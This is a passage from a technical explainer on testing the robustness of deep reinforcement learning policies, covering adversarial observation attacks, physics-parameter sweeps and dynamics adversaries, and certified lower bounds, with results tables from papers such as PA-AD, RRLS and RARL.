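4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the director.

On Ant, the director outputs 8 torques instead of 111 perturbations. In an Atari game, it picks one of at most 18 actions.

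If the victim is stochastic, the director instead chooses a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, such as less "left" and more "right". The actor then shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that some worst-case adversary always shifts them this far. This holds because when the victim's behaviour changes along a straight line in only one state, its value changes monotonically, so if a partial shift lowers the value, going further can't raise it again.

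The paper also proves that PA-AD's formulation is optimal. This holds for a deterministic victim because the director can specify whichever action the worst-case adversary would cause in a state, and a perfect actor will find an observation that triggers it. In practice, the actor takes a single FGSM step. If that step misses an observation that would have worked, the director wrongly learns that the action can't be triggered.

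PA-AD therefore fails when the gradients fail. It would also fail against the median filter, because its actor targets only the current action. SA-RL could in principle learn to exploit the filter's delay.

| | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it learns | A critic for the unattacked victim | A perturbation for each state | A target action or direction for each state |
| Uses the victim's gradients | Yes | No | Yes |
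| Optimal formulation | No | Yes | Yes, if the actor is exact |
| Typical failure | Ignores later attacks | Too many coordinates | Actor misled by gradients |

The Atari results show that an optimal formulation helps little if the search fails. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* trained SA-RL and PA-AD for the same number of steps against DQN agents and compared them with FGSM, which needs no training. The perturbation budgets ranged from 0.0002 to 0.001.

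| Game | No attack | FGSM | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 94 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 20 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 1,693 | 256 |

SA-RL did almost no damage in these games, even though it optimizes the right objective and FGSM doesn't. A tester who relied on SA-RL's theoretical guarantee would have called these very fragile agents robust.

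In MuJoCo, where observations are much smaller, SA-RL is competitive. Each cell below lists the returns under Robust Sarsa, SA-RL and PA-AD, in that order.

| Task | Undefended PPO | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 794 / 636 / 160 | 1,130 / 1,076 / 856 |
| Walker2d | 1,336 / 1,086 / 804 | 3,808 / 2,908 / 1,042 |
| HalfCheetah | 489 / −660 / −356 | 3,283 / 3,028 / 2,512 |
| Ant | 268 / −872 / −2,580 | 3,412 / 2,511 / −1,296 |

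PA-AD's advantage is largest on Ant, which has the most sensor readings. There it lowered SA-PPO's return from 2,511, which looked like solid robustness, to −1,296.

SA-RL did more damage than PA-AD to undefended PPO on HalfCheetah, although the paper's abstract claims that PA-AD "universally outperforms" earlier attacks. SA-RL also reduced PA-ATLA's return on Hopper to 1,529, while PA-AD, the attack PA-ATLA had trained against, reduced it only to 2,521. Testing PA-ATLA with PA-AD alone would have overstated its robustness on Hopper by about 1,000 points.

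### An evaluation with 2,328 attackers

Trained attackers have their own settings, such as learning rates, and a badly tuned attacker makes a fragile victim look robust. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with a large search. They tested eight training methods on three MuJoCo tasks and ran 2,328 attackers against each of the 24 victims. They report that earlier studies used far fewer, such as 30, 50 or 216.

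| Attack | Settings tried | Attackers (three seeds each) | CPU-hours per victim | Minutes per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Sarsa | 144 | 432 | 172 | 24 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 | 275 | 28 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 | 935 | 43 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 | 1,382 | |

The paper describes each attacker as a different configuration, but its search grid contains 776 configurations with three random seeds each. SA-RL and PA-AD trained for 2 million steps, and Robust Sarsa's critic trained for either 200,000 or 1 million steps, depending on whether λ was zero. Each attacker then ran for 1,000 episodes.

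Attacking one victim took 1,382 CPU-hours, which would be about 22 hours on a 64-core machine. Attacking all 24 victims took about 33,000 CPU-hours, not counting the attacks used to choose which agents to report. By comparison, training a victim took two to three hours of elapsed time.

Three of the methods were SA-Reg, RADIAL and WocaR-RL, each built on PPO. Two more added SA-Reg's penalty to RADIAL and to WocaR-RL. The last three were new methods called RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". The RaC methods adjust the weight of the robustness term during training, raising it while the agent fails an estimated robustness requirement and lowering it once the agent meets the requirement. RaC-SA and RaC-Radial limit the gap between nominal and worst-case return, and RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case return doesn't fall from one update to the next.

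Each cell gives the nominal return, the return under the strongest attack, and the name of that attack. RS stands for Robust Sarsa.

| Method | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 → 3,796 (RS) | 3,555 → 1,129 (SA-RL) | 6,129 → 401 (SA-RL) |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 → 4,802 (RS) | 2,276 → 1,074 (SA-RL) | 5,763 → 3,866 (SA-RL) |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 (RS) | 3,487 → 859 (RS) | 3,114 → 543 (RS) |
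| RADIAL with SA-Reg | 5,272 → 4,614 (RS) | 2,877 → 1,054 (SA-RL) | 4,588 → 3,977 (PA-AD) |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 → 3,728 (SA-RL) | 2,617 → 1,487 (SA-RL) | 5,585 → 4,644 (PA-AD) |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 → −89 (SA-RL) | 3,317 → 596 (RS) | 6,403 → 185 (RS) |
| WocaR-RL with SA-Reg | 4,786 → 4,397 (RS) | 3,147 → 1,151 (RS) | 4,800 → 4,444 (RS) |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 → 4,670 (RS) | 2,782 → 1,157 (RS) | 4,434 → 1,603 (PA-AD) |

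SA-Reg lost 93 per cent of its return on Walker2d, even though this agent had already passed a preliminary round in which Andam and colleagues tested candidates against 40 Robust Sarsa attackers and discarded the weakest. RADIAL lost less than 1 per cent on HalfCheetah but 75 per cent on Hopper and 83 per cent on Walker2d, so the method doesn't protect agents in general. RADIAL's HalfCheetah agent also had the lowest nominal return of the eight agents on that task. It may have learned a slower gait that hardly depends on its sensors, which a tester could check by showing it observations from unrelated episodes.

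No attack was the strongest against every victim. Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return for 13 of the 24 victims, SA-RL for 8 and PA-AD for 3, even though PA-AD had three times as many attackers as Robust Sarsa. Many of the margins were too small to matter much. For example, RADIAL on HalfCheetah returned between 4,028 and 4,037 under all three attacks. Others were large, as with RaC-Mono on Walker2d, which returned 2,667 under Robust Sarsa and 3,108 under SA-RL, but only 1,603 under PA-AD.

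Using only one of the three attacks can overstate a victim's return. Measured against the lowest return under any of the three, the overstatement would have been up to about 1,060 points with Robust Sarsa alone, 1,500 with SA-RL and 780 with PA-AD. On this measure PA-AD is the safest single choice, although it produces the lowest return least often and takes by far the most computation.

The contrast with the earlier MuJoCo table, where PA-AD usually won, suggests that an attack's rank depends heavily on tuning, though these victims may simply have different weaknesses. Andam and colleagues don't say which settings produced the strongest attackers, so other testers can't yet use the results to run a smaller search. They also don't show how the lowest return falls as the number of attackers grows, so readers can't tell whether 200 attackers would have been enough or whether even 2,328 were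 too few.

The returns are interquartile means, which average only the middle half of the episodes. A policy that earns 5,000 in 80 per cent of episodes and nothing in the others has an interquartile mean of 5,000, but a mean of 4,000 and a standard deviation of 2,000. RaC-Radial on Walker2d has similar figures under Robust Sarsa, with an interquartile mean of 4,849 and a standard deviation of 2,002, so it probably fails completely in some episodes. SA-Reg on the same task has an interquartile mean of only 401 under SA-RL, but its standard deviation is 2,097, so it probably still walked well in some episodes, and its mean return may be well above 401. Since the worst-case return is an expected value, the ordinary mean bounds it, rather than the interquartile mean.

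With these reservations, the results support two conclusions about training. Adding SA-Reg's penalty to RADIAL and WocaR-RL raised their return under every attack on every task, and a RaC method had the highest return under the strongest attack in each task. Andam and colleagues explain the first result with new bounds on the loss of value, which include the penalty alongside each method's own objective. They also correct the constant in SA-Reg's original bound from 19,802 to 20,000 for γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1.

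The RaC agents exceed the loss limits they were trained with, though. Judging by the paper's separate test of different tolerances, RaC-SA was trained with a permitted loss of 10 per cent on Walker2d and 20 per cent on Hopper, but it lost 33 per cent and 53 per cent respectively. The limit applies to the discounted return of the stochastic policy during training, and the algorithm only estimates whether the agent meets it, so this training constraint is not a certified bound.

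### Attackers with less access

A tester normally has the victim's network and can run it as often as needed. Real attackers may have neither advantage. Attacks designed to work without them show how serious the threat is in practice, but are weaker tests of the worst case.

An attacker needs less interaction with the environment if it learns a dynamics model. Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) introduced this idea for continuous control in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*. They train a network to predict the next state from the current state and action, then use it to plan several steps ahead and find perturbations that steer the agent towards a chosen bad state. They reported that this did more damage than attacks without a model on four simulated tasks, including a walker and a humanoid. In the delivery example, planning two steps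 ahead is enough to find the cliff path. However, the model's errors accumulate over the planned steps, so the real agent may never reach the target state.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, removed access to the victim almost entirely. They attacked controllers that earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low, for example by staying inside a corridor. The attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and its own copy of the task environment. It doesn't know the safety rule. The attack has four stages:

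1. Fit a dynamics model to the recordings.
2. Train a substitute policy in the task environment. Alongside it, train a score that is low for states in the safe recordings and high for states that the substitute visits. The score stands in for the unknown safety rule.
3. At each step of the attack, use 25 gradient steps to find a perturbation within ε that makes the substitute take an action whose predicted next state has a high score.
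4. Show the perturbed observation to the real victim.

All the gradients come from the attacker's own models, so the attack works only if the victim reacts to the perturbation roughly as the substitute does.

It often did. The table gives the average safety cost per episode at the largest budget Fan and colleagues report for each task. In the first four tasks, an episode lasts at most 300 steps and each step adds at most 1 to the safety cost.

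| Task | Budget | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| DroneRun | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| DroneCircle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |
| MetaDrive | 0.007 | 0.01 | 11.93 |

The attack raised the cost more than random noise did in 12 of 15 cases, across three budgets per task. In 7 of those 12 it also beat two attacks that used the victim's own critics. Recordings from another controller for the same task worked about as well as the victim's own, with a median cost 1.03 times as high.

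The three failures were on CarRun and DroneRun at the smaller budgets. On DroneRun with a budget of 0.10, the attack produced a cost of 65.6. In a smaller set of 20 episodes, random noise produced 128.8, and the same attack with the victim's real gradients produced 267.1. The score was therefore a good guide to harmful states, and the weakness was in the substitute.

A test that measured only return would have missed much of this damage. On MetaDrive, the average return fell only from 256.5 to 246.7 at the largest budget, but the driving controller went from almost never speeding to speeding about 12 times per episode. On DroneRun, as the budget grew, return under attack rose from 829 to 964 and the safety cost rose from 9 to 256. For a controller with safety limits, the tester has to attack the safety cost as well as the return.

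Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They perturbed the 130 numbers that its camera encoder and speed sensors pass to the policy, with a budget of 0.1, but did not alter the camera image. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. It left the track in 10 of 25 runs under two simpler attacks that used the same substitute policy, and in none of 5 runs under random noise.

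Their tests of defended controllers show why the failure of such an attack is weak evidence of robustness. On CarCircle with a budget of 0.10, the best version of SA-Reg's penalty cut the cost under attack from 96.8 to 0.8, which suggests almost complete protection. When the attacker could use the victim's own gradients, the cost was 7.5, which is still low but more than nine times the figure without that access.

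### Perturbations outside the norm ball

All the attacks described so far keep each reading within ε of its true value, so a single success can refute a claim of robustness within the same norm ball. Some attacks on image-based agents deliberately use perturbations outside that ball.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that recent defences look strong mainly because norm-ball attacks can hardly change what an image shows, even with a fairly large budget. Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. The frames look realistic and fit the preceding ones but show a different situation from the true one. They report that SHIFT breaks the existing defences, including the most sophisticated.

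In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) used much simpler changes, such as altering a frame's brightness and contrast, blurring it or rotating it slightly. These changes don't depend on the policy, so the attacker needs no access to it. They still seriously reduced the agents' performance, and agents with adversarial training performed worse under them than ordinary agents did.

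Neither result refutes a norm-ball claim unless the changes fit inside the norm ball. Suppose the claim covers changes of up to 1/255, or about 0.004, per pixel. Brightening every pixel by 0.003 is within that limit, but brightening every pixel by 0.02 is five times the limit. Moving the ball in a game by one pixel changes some pixels by the full difference between ball and background. If that difference is 0.5, the change is more than a hundred times the limit, although a person would barely notice it. The tester should compute the largest change to any pixel before treating a successful attack as a refutation.

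These attacks test a different claim, that the policy tolerates changes that look natural. This is often closer to what users want, since a real camera is more likely to tilt than to add a carefully chosen pattern of tiny errors. Korkmaz's finding about adversarial training suggests that training a policy to be robust inside a small norm ball may not make it robust to natural changes, and may even make it less so.

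A low return under SHIFT is harder to interpret. If the attack can move the ball to another plausible place in every frame, the frames may no longer contain the information the agent needs, in which case no policy could play well. In the three-state example, where the adversary may show any state, even the best policy earns only half the nominal return from S₁. The tester therefore needs to run other policies under the same attack, including one trained against it. If they all fail, the perturbation set may be too large for the test to reveal anything about the victim. The set is also hard to specify, because its limits depend on what the diffusion model has learned to generate.

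Brightness and rotation don't have this problem, because a tester can state the set exactly, for instance as rotations of up to 3 degrees combined with brightness changes of up to 10 per cent. This set has only two dimensions, so trying 7 angles and 11 brightness levels takes 77 images per step. SA-RL also becomes practical for images, because the attacker outputs only two numbers instead of thousands. It can learn when to rotate the image and by how much, so it can test the policy against rotations that vary over time, which a fixed rotation can't do.

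## Tests that change the dynamics

Attacks on observations leave the robot's body and surroundings as they were in training. In practice, a robot with accurate sensors may still have a heavier load, a more slippery floor or weaker motors than it had in the simulator. To test for this, researchers change these properties in the simulator, keep the observations accurate and measure the frozen policy's return.

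### Parameter sweeps

In a parameter sweep, the tester varies a physical quantity, such as a mass, a friction coefficient, gravity or the torque a motor delivers for a given command, and runs the policy at evenly spaced values across a range. A plot of return against the parameter shows how far the simulator can change before the policy fails. With two or three parameters, the tester runs the policy on a grid of their combined values.

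A sweep over simulator parameters doesn't use the policy's gradients, so gradient masking can't distort the results, and it works just as well for a policy with memory or a filter. Each altered simulator also follows the laws of physics, while an adversary that picks next states freely may choose physically impossible ones.

Every simulator on the grid belongs to the range, so the lowest expected return on the grid is an upper bound on the worst-case return over the range. A coarse grid can miss the worst point. For example, if a walker falls only at friction values between 0.52 and 0.58, a grid that tests 0.5 and then 0.6 misses the falls. But a finer grid can soon have too many simulators to test, especially when there are many parameters. Ten values for each of 3 parameters make 1,000 simulators, and ten values for each of 13 make ten trillion. With many parameters, the tester has to sample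 simulators at random or run a search that moves towards low returns.

The lowest score on a grid can also be too low by chance. Suppose a policy's true return is 3,000 in all of 1,000 simulators, and each measured average has a standard error of 200. The lowest average will then be about 2,350. Running fresh episodes in the few worst simulators removes this error.

### The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite

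In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) tried to standardise these sweeps. Their Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite has six MuJoCo tasks, each with ranges for sets of one, two or three parameters, except the pendulum, which has at most two. The table gives the largest set for each task, with the reference value in brackets.

| Task | Altered parameters |
|---|---|
| Ant | Torso mass 0.1–3 (0.33), front left leg mass 0.01–3 (0.04), front right leg mass 0.01–3 (0.06) |
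| HalfCheetah | Friction 0.1–4 (0.4), torso mass 0.1–7 (6.36), back thigh mass 0.1–3 (1.53) |
| Hopper | Friction 0.1–3 (1), torso mass 0.1–3 (3.53), thigh mass 0.1–4 (3.93) |
| HumanoidStandup | Torso mass 0.1–16 (8.32), right foot mass 0.1–5 (1.77), left thigh mass 0.1–8 (4.53) |
| InvertedPendulum | Pole mass 1–31 (4.9), cart mass 1–11 (9.42) |
| Walker | Friction 0.1–4 (0.7), torso mass 0.1–5 (3.53), thigh mass 0.1–6 (3.93) |

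These changes are severe. One of Ant's legs can become 75 times as heavy as normal, or nine times the torso's normal mass. On Hopper, the reference torso mass lies outside the tested range, so the grid doesn't include the simulator settings an ordinary policy trains with.

Zouitine and colleagues ran the suite on every task except the pendulum. They started from TD3, an ordinary actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions, and compared it with four methods built on top of it:

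- **Domain randomisation** draws new parameters from the range at the start of each training episode.
- **M2TD3** trains an adversary to pick the parameters in the range that give the lowest value. Its critic takes the parameters as an extra input.
- **RARL** trains the agent against an adversary that disturbs its motion.
- **NR-MDP** mixes the agent's action with one that an adversary chose.

Each method was trained for 5 million steps with ten random seeds, then run for five episodes per seed in every simulator on a uniform grid. Each cell below gives the average return over the grid, then the lowest.

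| Training | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | HumanoidStandup | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 2,600 / −124 | 2,351 / −546 | 733 / 69 | 100,533 / 64,577 | 2,965 / 114 |
| Domain randomisation | 7,501 / 20 | 6,170 / 2,211 | 1,688 / 245 | 110,940 / 64,887 | 4,611 / 1,318 |
| M2TD3 | 5,577 / 2,323 | 4,001 / 2,032 | 1,193 / 274 | 109,598 / 71,901 | 4,311 / 2,214 |
| RARL | 4,651 / 960 | 207 / −212 | 276 / 170 | 104,765 / 67,822 | 2,493 / 360 |
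| NR-MDP | 4,198 / −745 | 1,389 / −819 | 340 / 6 | 92,972 / 48,318 | 1,501 / 16 |

Domain randomisation had the highest average return on all five tasks, and M2TD3 had the highest worst-case return on four. But returns varied widely between seeds. M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomisation is about ten standard errors on Ant, slightly under two on Walker, and less than one on Hopper and HumanoidStandup. So the evidence that worst-case training gives better worst-case returns than domain randomisation comes mostly from Ant.

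The paper's main tables rescale these returns so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1, which hides how poor some of them are. On Hopper, a score of 1 corresponds to a worst-case return of 274, less than a tenth of what a good policy gets in the standard simulator. The paper's text also reverses the comparison between RARL and domain randomisation. RARL has a higher worst-case return on Ant and HumanoidStandup, and a lower one on the other three tasks.

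### Why domain randomisation is a necessary comparison

Domain randomisation maximises a policy's average return over the range of simulator parameters, while robust training maximises its minimum return. Suppose one policy earns 5,000 in nine simulators out of ten and nothing in the tenth, while another earns 3,000 in all ten. The first is better under domain randomisation because its average is 4,500, and the second is better under robust training because its minimum is 3,000. The Ant results have this pattern.

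Both methods train on varied physics, whereas TD3 trains only on the reference simulator. If a robust method beats only TD3, its whole advantage may come from the variety. On HalfCheetah, M2TD3 raised the worst-case return from −546 to 2,032, but training with random parameters gave 2,211, so the gain is not evidence that worst-case training adds anything beyond variety.

Both methods need the same range for a fair comparison. A policy randomised over a narrow range will fail outside it, and one randomised over a very wide range may learn a cautious gait that does poorly everywhere. In the suite, domain randomisation and M2TD3 trained on the same ranges that the grid covers, so their scores don't show how they would cope with changes they weren't trained on.

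### Adversaries that act during the episode

A grid keeps the parameters fixed for a whole episode, but Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an adversary that acts at every step. In their method, RARL, the adversary sees the true state and pushes chosen points on the robot's body, such as Hopper's foot, or HalfCheetah's torso and both feet. They used the control-theory idea that a modelling error behaves like an extra force. For example, higher friction resembles a force at the foot opposing motion.

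The agent and the adversary take turns to train, as in ATLA, and the budget is the largest force that the adversary may apply.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with RARL and 50 with TRPO. They then tested them in three ways:

- **Without disturbances**, the best RARL policy earned 5,854 on Walker2d and 5,444 on HalfCheetah, compared with 5,418 and 5,093 for TRPO. On Hopper and a swimming task the two were about equal.
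- **With a new adversary** trained against each frozen policy, RARL kept a higher return, as one would expect of agents that had trained against adversaries of the same kind.
- **With altered mass and friction**, RARL's return fell more slowly than TRPO's. This is the most informative test, since neither method had trained on such changes.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" doesn't compare RARL with a policy trained on random forces or random masses, so it is unclear how much the learned adversary contributed. The later results from the suite are less favourable to RARL. It beat TD3 in the worst case on all five tasks, but its average return was lower than TD3's on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker.

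An adversary that acts at each step can exploit timing. On the pendulum task, when the cart was moving fast under an upright pole, the learned adversary pushed in the direction of the cart's motion, so the cart had to speed up further to keep the pole from falling. On Hopper, it held the body back while it was in the air and pushed upwards while it was on the ground to reduce the foot's grip, a combination that no fixed friction value can produce.

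The same applies if the adversary changes parameters instead of applying forces. A walker that copes with both ice and carpet might still fall if the surface changes from one to the other mid-stride. The better test depends on the claim. The grid suits a claim about a robot that carries an unknown load all day, while the forces suit a claim about one that works in gusts of wind.

A policy's performance against one adversary is weak evidence of how it will perform against another. In the suite, NR-MDP scored 10,990 on HalfCheetah against the action adversary it had trained with, but on the grid its average return was 1,389 and its worst was −819. The high score may also be partly due to a weak adversary, since it had learned alongside the agent and never trained against the finished policy. A test should freeze the victim and then train a new adversary against it, as Pinto and colleagues did.

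Force limits are also hard to interpret. Pinto and colleagues describe strengthening the adversary as training for a smaller fraction of worst-case outcomes. The usual measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean return over the worst fraction α of episodes. *ACReL* (2021) argues that nobody can convert a force limit into a particular α. It replaces the limit on each step with a budget for the whole episode, so the adversary can't apply its strongest disturbance at every step.

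### From a parameter range to a Wasserstein ball

Unlike a range of masses, the radius of a Wasserstein ball measures how far the next state moves. Suppose a motor pushes a body of mass 1 with a force of 10 for 0.01 seconds. The body gains a velocity of 0.1, but with a mass of 2 it would gain only 0.05, so the altered next state is about 0.05 from the reference. With a force of 1, the distance is only 0.005. Under the stronger force, halving the mass moves the next state by 0.1, twice as far as doubling it does. The same change in mass can therefore produce different distances depending on the force, and equal changes in a parameter don't move the next state by equal distances.

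The tester has to estimate these distances to find out whether a low return in an altered simulator refutes a claim about a rectangular ball. At each step of the test, they can copy the current state into the reference simulator, apply the same action and compare the two next states. Only the state-action pairs that the policy visits matter, because a rectangular adversary could use the altered dynamics at those pairs and the reference dynamics everywhere else without changing the return. If no distance at those pairs exceeds ε, the altered simulator is a valid counterexample.

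If some distances exceed ε, the simulator can still supply a valid attack. When a pair's distance d exceeds ε, the adversary uses the altered next state with probability (ε/d)^p and the reference next state otherwise. With ε = 0.01 and p = 2, the body would respond as if its mass were 2 on 4 per cent of the steps with the strong push.

High returns throughout a sweep give much weaker support to a claim about the ball, because the altered simulators are only a sample of the dynamics that the ball allows. They leave out rare jumps and masses that vary from state to state.

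### Adversarial diffusion

AD-RRL, the method of Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025), in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prepares an agent for altered physics without access to the simulator's parameters. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the policy in the reference simulator and store the trajectories.
2. Train a diffusion model to generate similar trajectories, and a second network to predict their return.
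3. Generate new trajectories, and at each denoising step push the states in the direction that lowers the predicted return.
4. Train the policy on these unfavourable trajectories.

The aim is to maximise CVaR, which can also be defined as the lowest mean return an adversary can cause by changing how likely each trajectory is. The adversary may make any trajectory up to 1/α times as likely, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. If nine of ten equally likely trajectories earn 1,000 and one earns 100, the mean is 910. At α = 0.2, the adversary can make the bad trajectory five times as likely, which lowers the mean to 550.

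Foffano and colleagues limit the size of each push to keep any trajectory from becoming more than 1/α times as likely. But their proof holds only at the centre of the shifted noise distribution. About half of the draws at each step exceed that step's share of the limit, so α is better understood as a strength setting than as a guarantee.

CVaR also corresponds only loosely to changes in physics. The adversary can reweight trajectories that the reference simulator already produces, but it can't create new ones. If the reference is deterministic, a robot with a heavier leg moves through states that the reference never produces from the same actions. AD-RRL's learned model is noisy, which adds some variety near the real trajectories. AD-RRL's return still dropped under extreme changes on some tasks, and Foffano and colleagues suggested that this was because the model seldom generates trajectories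 so unlike the reference.

The policies were trained for 1.5 million steps in the reference simulator and then tested on five MuJoCo tasks with changes to mass, friction, gravity or motor strength. AD-RRL matched or beat six other methods in most of these tests. The comparison with PolyGRAD is the most useful because AD-RRL extends that diffusion method, mainly by steering it towards low returns. AD-RRL handled large changes better than PolyGRAD. In the reference simulator, it scored 4,358 on Walker to PolyGRAD's 3,489, but PolyGRAD was slightly ahead on Hopper, with 3,347 to 3,280.

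AD-RRL's lead over the established robust methods is less convincing. M2TD3 earned only 362 on the unaltered Hopper, which means its policy could barely hop in the reference simulator and is a poor baseline for robustness. Domain randomisation with PPO earned 2,316, less than the 2,999 of ordinary PPO. Foffano and colleagues also gave the methods without a learned model 3 million steps, and AD-RRL was still equal or better on average, but the suite's M2TD3 agents trained for 5 million.

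### Smoother critics

In *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) build on State-Conservative Policy Optimization, which trains an agent on the worst next state within a norm ball. They search for that state with ten steps of projected gradient descent. They also smooth the critic by penalising the squared size of its gradient, for the same reason as in Robust Sarsa.

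One test scaled mass and friction in a version of Ant by factors from 0.2 to 1.8, producing an 11 × 11 grid of simulators with the reference at its centre. The reported score for each distance from the centre, counted in grid steps, was the lowest average return among the simulators at that distance. The robust agents in the table used ε = 0.003.

| Grid steps from the reference | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
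|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6,340 | 6,221 | 5,537 | 4,993 | 4,422 | 4,005 |
| Worst next state, ordinary critic | 5,998 | 5,755 | 5,399 | 4,714 | 4,211 | 3,764 |
| Worst next state, smooth critic | 6,985 | 6,886 | 6,263 | 5,539 | 4,795 | 4,223 |

Training on worst next states alone did worse than PPO at every distance, and adding the smooth critic reversed this. The smooth-critic agent's lead over PPO is 10 per cent in the reference simulator, 13 per cent at two steps and 5 per cent at the edge of the grid. This lead looks more like the result of better training in general than of particular resistance to altered physics. Chen and colleagues didn't test PPO with a smooth critic and no search for worst states, so the smooth critic alone may account for the whole gain. They also didn't test a policy trained with domain randomisation.

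The paper's largest reported gains, 60 and 66 per cent, come from a pole-balancing task and use the best ε for each distance. At the edge of that grid, PPO earned 223. The new method earned 215, 357, 143, 314 and 250 as ε rose from 0.001 to 0.01, an average of 256. With four seeds per setting, jumps like these are probably mostly noise.

They also tested a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, with loads of 2 and 4 kilograms at three speeds. The new policy's actions changed less from step to step in all six tests, and it followed the commanded speed more closely in three. In simulation, under the most extreme changes to torso mass and friction, PPO scored higher than all four versions of the new method when trotting and higher than three of the four when bounding. Hardware tests are valuable because a real robot differs from its simulator in ways no list of parameters covers, but six conditions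 are too few to rank two methods.

### When no policy could solve the altered task

A low worst-case return may mean that the policy is weak or that the test is too hard. Pinto and colleagues note that an adversary with enough force can always stop the agent. If a test uses a grid of simulators and no policy can succeed in one of them, every policy has the same worst-case return, and the test can't be used to rank them.

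Results from other policies can rule this out. On Ant, M2TD3's worst-case return of 2,323 means it averages at least that much in every simulator on the grid, so domain randomisation's worst-case return of 20 is due to a weakness in its policy. On Hopper, no method's worst-case return exceeded 274. Either no policy can do much better in some of those simulators, or all five methods failed to find good policies for them.

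To decide between these, the tester can train a specialist in the worst simulator alone and compare its return with the victim's. If the specialist earns 3,000 where the victim earns 274, the task is solvable. If the specialist also fails, the test is inconclusive, because its training may have gone wrong. The specialist has an advantage over the victim, since it needs to handle only one simulator. For example, suppose a motor may be wired normally or in reverse. A specialist can master either version, but a policy that reacts only to the current observation can't master both, because it can't tell which one it has. A policy with memory could find out by trying the motor once.

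Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, build solvability into the perturbation set. Their example is a narrow bridge. Strong interference in open country does no lasting harm, but the same interference on the bridge makes crossing impossible, however long the agent trains. They therefore allow an attack at a state-action pair only if the best policy adapted to that attack can still earn

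Q_worst + α · (Q_nominal − Q_worst),

where Q_nominal is the best achievable value without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest one. (This α is unrelated to the one in CVaR.) If these values are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, every permitted attack leaves at least 68 within reach. A victim that earns 30 has then lost at least 38 points that a better policy could have kept.

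In a gridworld with altered dynamics, the radius of the perturbation set was based on an estimated order-2 Wasserstein distance between next states. The ordinary robust policy was so cautious that it avoided the route to the goal, but with α = 0.3 the agent reached the goal.

For larger tasks nobody knows the best achievable values, so Schott and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the agent in place of the best policy. A critic estimates this copy's return for each attack strength, and the attacker picks the greatest strength that meets the condition. They tested this only with attacks on observations, using HalfCheetah and three seeds, and left attacks on the dynamics of such tasks to future work. Agents trained with α = 0.6 earned higher returns at every tested attack strength than agents trained with a fixed or random strength.

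A tester could easily apply the same rule to a parameter sweep, using specialists in place of the best policy. Suppose specialists earn a return of 3,000 in the reference simulator and 200 in the hardest one. At α = 0.3, the tester would take the worst case only over simulators where a specialist earns at least 1,040. The tester should fix α before running the victim. The tester should also publish the returns in the excluded simulators, because a real robot may meet those conditions.

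## Lower bounds and problems with known answers

Every test described so far gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. A certified lower bound works from the other side. It is a proof that no adversary in the perturbation set can push the expected return below some value, so

certified lower bound ≤ worst-case return ≤ lowest attacked return.

If a proof guarantees a return of at least 3,800 and the strongest attack lowers the return to 4,000, the tester knows the worst case to within 200 points. If the proof guarantees only 0, either the attack is weak or the proof is loose, and the tester can't tell which from these numbers alone. Proofs for neural network policies are usually loose, so testers also need small problems where they can compute the worst case exactly and see how close an attack comes to it.

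### Certifying one action

Convex relaxation bounds everything that a policy network could output for any observation in the norm ball. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, works layer by layer:

1. Replace each reading sᵢ with the interval from sᵢ − ε to sᵢ + ε.
2. For each unit in the next layer, find the lowest possible weighted sum by taking the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. Find the highest sum the opposite way.
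3. Apply the activation function to both ends. This is valid for ReLU units because their output never falls when their input rises.
4. Repeat to the last layer.
5. Certify the preferred action if its lowest possible Q-value is above the highest possible Q-value of every other action.

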